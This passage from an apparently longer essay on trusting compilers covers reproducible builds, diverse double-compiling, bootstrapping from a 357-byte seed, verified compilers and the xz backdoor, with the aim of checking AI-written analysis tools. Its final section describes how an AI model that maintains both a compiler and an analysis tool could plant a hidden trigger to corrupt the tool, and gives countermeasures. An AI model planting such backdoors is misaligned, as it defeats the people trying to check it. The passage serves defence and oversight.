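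Builds that nobody has tampered with often differ too, because compilers can record the time of the build or the name of the folder it ran in. Distributors have to remove such differences before a mismatch can be evidence of tampering. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian, a large Linux distribution, must ship reproducible packages. Debian's software now blocks new packages that fail the reproducibility check from entering "testing", the collection that becomes the next release. It also blocks updates that would make a reproducible package already in testing unreproducible. In a follow-up message, *Re*, Gevers (2026) expects some exceptions.

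Reproducible builds do not expose Thompson's backdoor, because if every party uses the same corrupted compiler, they all produce the same corrupted file. Using a different compiler avoids that problem, but two compilers translate the same source into different instructions, so the files do not match even when neither compiler is corrupted.

### Compiling a compiler twice

Henry Spencer suggested a way around this in a short online post in 1998, and Wheeler developed it into a method called diverse double-compiling. Suppose users want to check a compiler A that, according to its makers, compiled itself from source code s. They also have a second compiler T, from an unrelated maker. They do the following:

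1. Compile s with T. Call the result B.
2. Compile s again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

A and B contain different instructions because different compilers produced them. But if A has not been tampered with, both do what s specifies. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will translate it differently, but both versions print 4. Here the program is a compiler, its input is s, and its output is another compiler. A and B should therefore produce the same output from s, so C should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and T does not, C will not contain the backdoor and will differ from A.

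If a different compiler produced A, such as an older version of A, users compile that compiler's source in step 1 and A's source in step 2.

Wheeler formally proved that if C equals A, then A does what its source code specifies, under three main assumptions:

- T translates the source in step 1 correctly, including any unusual features of the language that the source relies on.
- T, the computers and the comparison program contain no trigger that affects the result.
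- The source in step 1 describes a compiler that translates s correctly.

T can be slow, lack features, or even contain backdoors aimed at other programs. A second proof shows that if A is honest and the other assumptions hold, C must equal A. One of those assumptions is that the compiler is deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. A mismatch between C and A therefore shows that some assumption is false, but not which one.

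A match also doesn't show that the source is free of malicious code. If s openly contains a trigger, A and C both contain it, so someone still has to read s. In a related attack, an attacker puts a backdoor in the source of version 2, uses version 2 to build version 3, and removes the backdoor from version 3's source. Reviewers who skip version 2 never see the backdoor. Wheeler recommends repeating the double compilation for every release before anyone uses it as a compiler.

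Wheeler tried the method on a small Lisp compiler with a backdoor like Thompson's. The corrupted compiler translated a factorial function exactly as the clean one did, but changed a login program when compiling it. Double-compiling exposed the backdoor, and the list of differences showed the code for the false login.

GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, was harder. With Intel's C compiler as T, Wheeler's first results did not match, and finding the reason took a long time. According to GCC's documentation, the build recompiled everything at each stage, but the scripts copied one library from an earlier stage, so the finished compiler was a mixture of two compilers' output. The files were identical once Wheeler corrected the build and used the same folder name in both processes.

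To defeat the method, an attacker has to plant a backdoor in T that has exactly the same effect on these compilations as the one in A. To make this harder, users can choose T at the last moment, keep the choice secret, or repeat the check with several compilers. Knight and Leveson's finding that independently written programs share mistakes matters less here, because two compilers may well mistranslate the same difficult line but are very unlikely to add the same self-copying backdoor by accident.

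### Starting from 357 bytes

T was itself compiled by an earlier compiler. Bootstrapping deals with this regress by building a compiler in small steps, starting from a program that people can read in full. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how a free software distribution does this from a 357-byte seed.

The seed can do little more than turn pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. It builds a slightly more capable translator, which builds the next, and so on up to M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple version of C. M2-Planet compiles Mes, which includes another C compiler. That compiler builds TinyCC, which builds an old version of GCC. Older GCC versions then build newer ones, up to modern GCC. More than 22,000 software packages depend on this chain.

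The Guix manual counts the seed as source code because it has a commented text version in which each pair of digits stands for one byte. Even if readers spent 12 minutes on every byte, as Pvote's reviewers did on every line, they would finish in about 71 hours. The later stages are also readable source code, but they are far longer.

The chain is not quite complete. When Guix announced it, the build steps still had to be run by Guile, a 25-megabyte compiled program about 73,000 times the size of the seed. A trigger in Guile could interfere with everything the chain builds. The Linux kernel on which the build ran had also not yet been built from the seed.

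The Guix project regards Thompson's attack as a symptom of missing or incomplete bootstrapping. Wheeler objects to relying on any single trusted compiler, because an attacker who corrupts it can corrupt everything it builds. The two approaches work well together, because if users check an existing compiler against a bootstrapped one, an attacker has to corrupt both.

### Compilers that come with a proof

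Users can also choose a compiler with a proof that it translates correctly. CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed, compiles a large subset of C. Its main theorem, proved in Rocq, is that the assembly code it produces behaves in a way that the C program allows. Even a rare trigger in the verified part of the translation would make the theorem false.

The theorem leaves out several things:

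- It ends at assembly code. An ordinary assembler and linker then turn that code into a file that a computer can run.
- CompCert itself has to run. Its developers convert the proved version into the OCaml language and compile it with an ordinary OCaml compiler, which could contain a backdoor like Thompson's.
- C gives no meaning to some operations, such as reading past the end of an array. If a program performs one, the theorem guarantees nothing about its behavior.

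A hostile builder could exploit the last exception by writing a tool that reads past the end of an array only on rare inputs. Users therefore need both a verified compiler and a proof that the tool never does this, such as the safety proofs described earlier.

CakeML, a verified compiler for a language in the ML family, leaves less unverified. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source inside a proof assistant, so the correctness theorem covers the compiler's own machine code. They still assume that the processor and operating system behave as the proof describes. The theorem also allows a compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory, which could leave users without an answer but would not produce a wrong one.

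A proof about the machine code itself, as in Necula's method or Anthropic's work on RISC-V programs, removes the need to trust the compiler that produced the code. An exported Lean proof doesn't need a compiler either, but the program that checks it must itself be compiled.

Verified compilers often produce slower programs, because each optimization needs its own proof. Wheeler points out that they still suit the role of T well, since speed hardly matters there.

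### The line missing from the xz repository

In March 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reported a backdoor in xz, a compression package that most Linux systems include. The backdoor interfered with ssh, a program for logging in to other computers. According to *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025), a maintainer using the name Jia Tan had inserted it over three years. Freund found it by chance after noticing that failed logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

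Most of the malicious code was in xz's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. But the build script line that activated it was only in the release archives, the packed copies of the source that Linux distributions download and compile. A reviewer who read every build script in the repository would not have seen that line.

The script added the backdoor only during certain kinds of build, including those that produce packages for major Linux distributions. Freund suspected that this restriction was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. Once installed, the backdoor checked its environment and stayed inactive under some debugging tools.

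The remedies in this section would have had very different results:

| Remedy | Would it have exposed the backdoor? |
|---|---|
| Recreate the release archive from the repository and compare | Yes, because of the extra line |
| Have several parties build the package from the published archive | No, because all of them would get the backdoor |
| Double-compile the compiler | No, because the compiler was honest |
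| Bootstrap the compiler from a readable seed | No, because an honest compiler would still build the altered source |

Comparing a release archive with its repository is hard. Josefsson explains in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) that archives usually contain many generated or copied files that are not in the repository, and that checking these files by hand is tedious. If developers make the archives reproducible, a program can do the comparison. In *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025), Malka proposes a related check that rebuilds suspect packages from independently obtained archives and compares the results bit for bit.

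Neither check would have removed the disguised files from the repository. A message in Sourceware's *Security warning about xz library compromise* also attributes much of the attack to social engineering, which technical measures do little to prevent. But Freund noted that no test in the first affected version used the supposed test files. Reviewers of an AI-written tool can ask what each file is for and reject data that nobody can explain. Users should then build the tool from exactly the files that the reviewers read.

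### What a ten-line tool runs on

The Python interpreter runs a typical attribution script. The script calls a numerical library, which calls compiled code for a graphics processor (GPU). The interpreter reads the script's source each time, so the script may never exist as a separate compiled program, but the interpreter itself is compiled.

Python also saves translated copies of the files that a program imports. By default, it uses a saved copy if the date and size recorded in it match those of the source file. A builder could supply a copy that matches on both but contains the swap. Users can avoid this by deleting all saved copies and letting Python make new ones.

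In principle, double-compiling can cover libraries and even the operating system, if users treat them as part of the compiler and have all their source code. For many tools, users lack some of that source code. Nvidia, for example, distributes some of its main GPU libraries only in compiled form, so outsiders cannot rebuild and compare them.

Users can instead run the same tool on two sets of software that share as little as possible, such as one numerical library on a GPU and another on an ordinary processor, and check that the scores agree. For the linear tool, the second version can use whole numbers in plain Python, without a numerical library. A tool for a large model needs slow versions of only the few operations it uses, just as T has to support only the features that one compiler's source uses.

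This comparison is weaker than matching two compiled files. Because of rounding, the scores will agree only within a tolerance, so a payload could reverse a close ranking without being detected. The comparison also tests only the inputs that users try. But someone studying a single model can run both versions on that model, and a payload in one library will then make the scores disagree unless the other library contains it too.

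Thompson warned that a backdoor in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, would be almost impossible to detect. Wheeler considers extending double-compiling to chips, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files, and manufacturers often keep the final layout secret even from a chip's designers.

### When the builder also maintains the compiler

Reviewers cannot read all of this, so they usually trust the compiler and other general tools, as Yee's review of Pvote did. Yee argued that it is hard to design a general tool to attack a voting program that does not exist yet, because the tool's authors cannot know what to look for. Wheeler makes the same argument for choosing an old compiler as T. A new compiler is a weaker check on an old one, because its authors could have studied the old one.

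The argument fails if the builder of the analysis tool also maintains the compiler, because the builder then does not have to predict anything. It can make the compiler respond to a harmless-looking pattern, such as an unusual sequence of variable names, and later write that pattern into any tool it wants to corrupt. If the compiler hides its part by Thompson's method, the swap need not be visible in the source code of either the compiler or the tool.

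Wheeler recognized this possibility but thought it would be difficult to carry out, because the attacker needs to control the new source code and know the triggers in the old compiler in detail. A company whose models write most of its code, including its build software, could give one model both that control and that knowledge.

A compiler older than the builder can still help. A compiler from 2020 cannot contain a trigger planted by a model from 2026, provided the copy really dates from 2020. To check this, Wheeler suggests comparing copies kept by different people and using more than one kind of digital fingerprint. Before compiling the tool, users can also rename variables in its source and reorder statements where the order makes no difference. This would break a trigger based on names, though not one based on the arithmetic itself.

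Old compilers also have accidental bugs, and a builder that knows of one can write correct source code that the bug turns into a wrong program. Compiling the tool with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the two programs' answers can expose this, but only on inputs that reach the miscompiled code. A verified compiler rules out such bugs in the part of the translation that its correctness proof covers.
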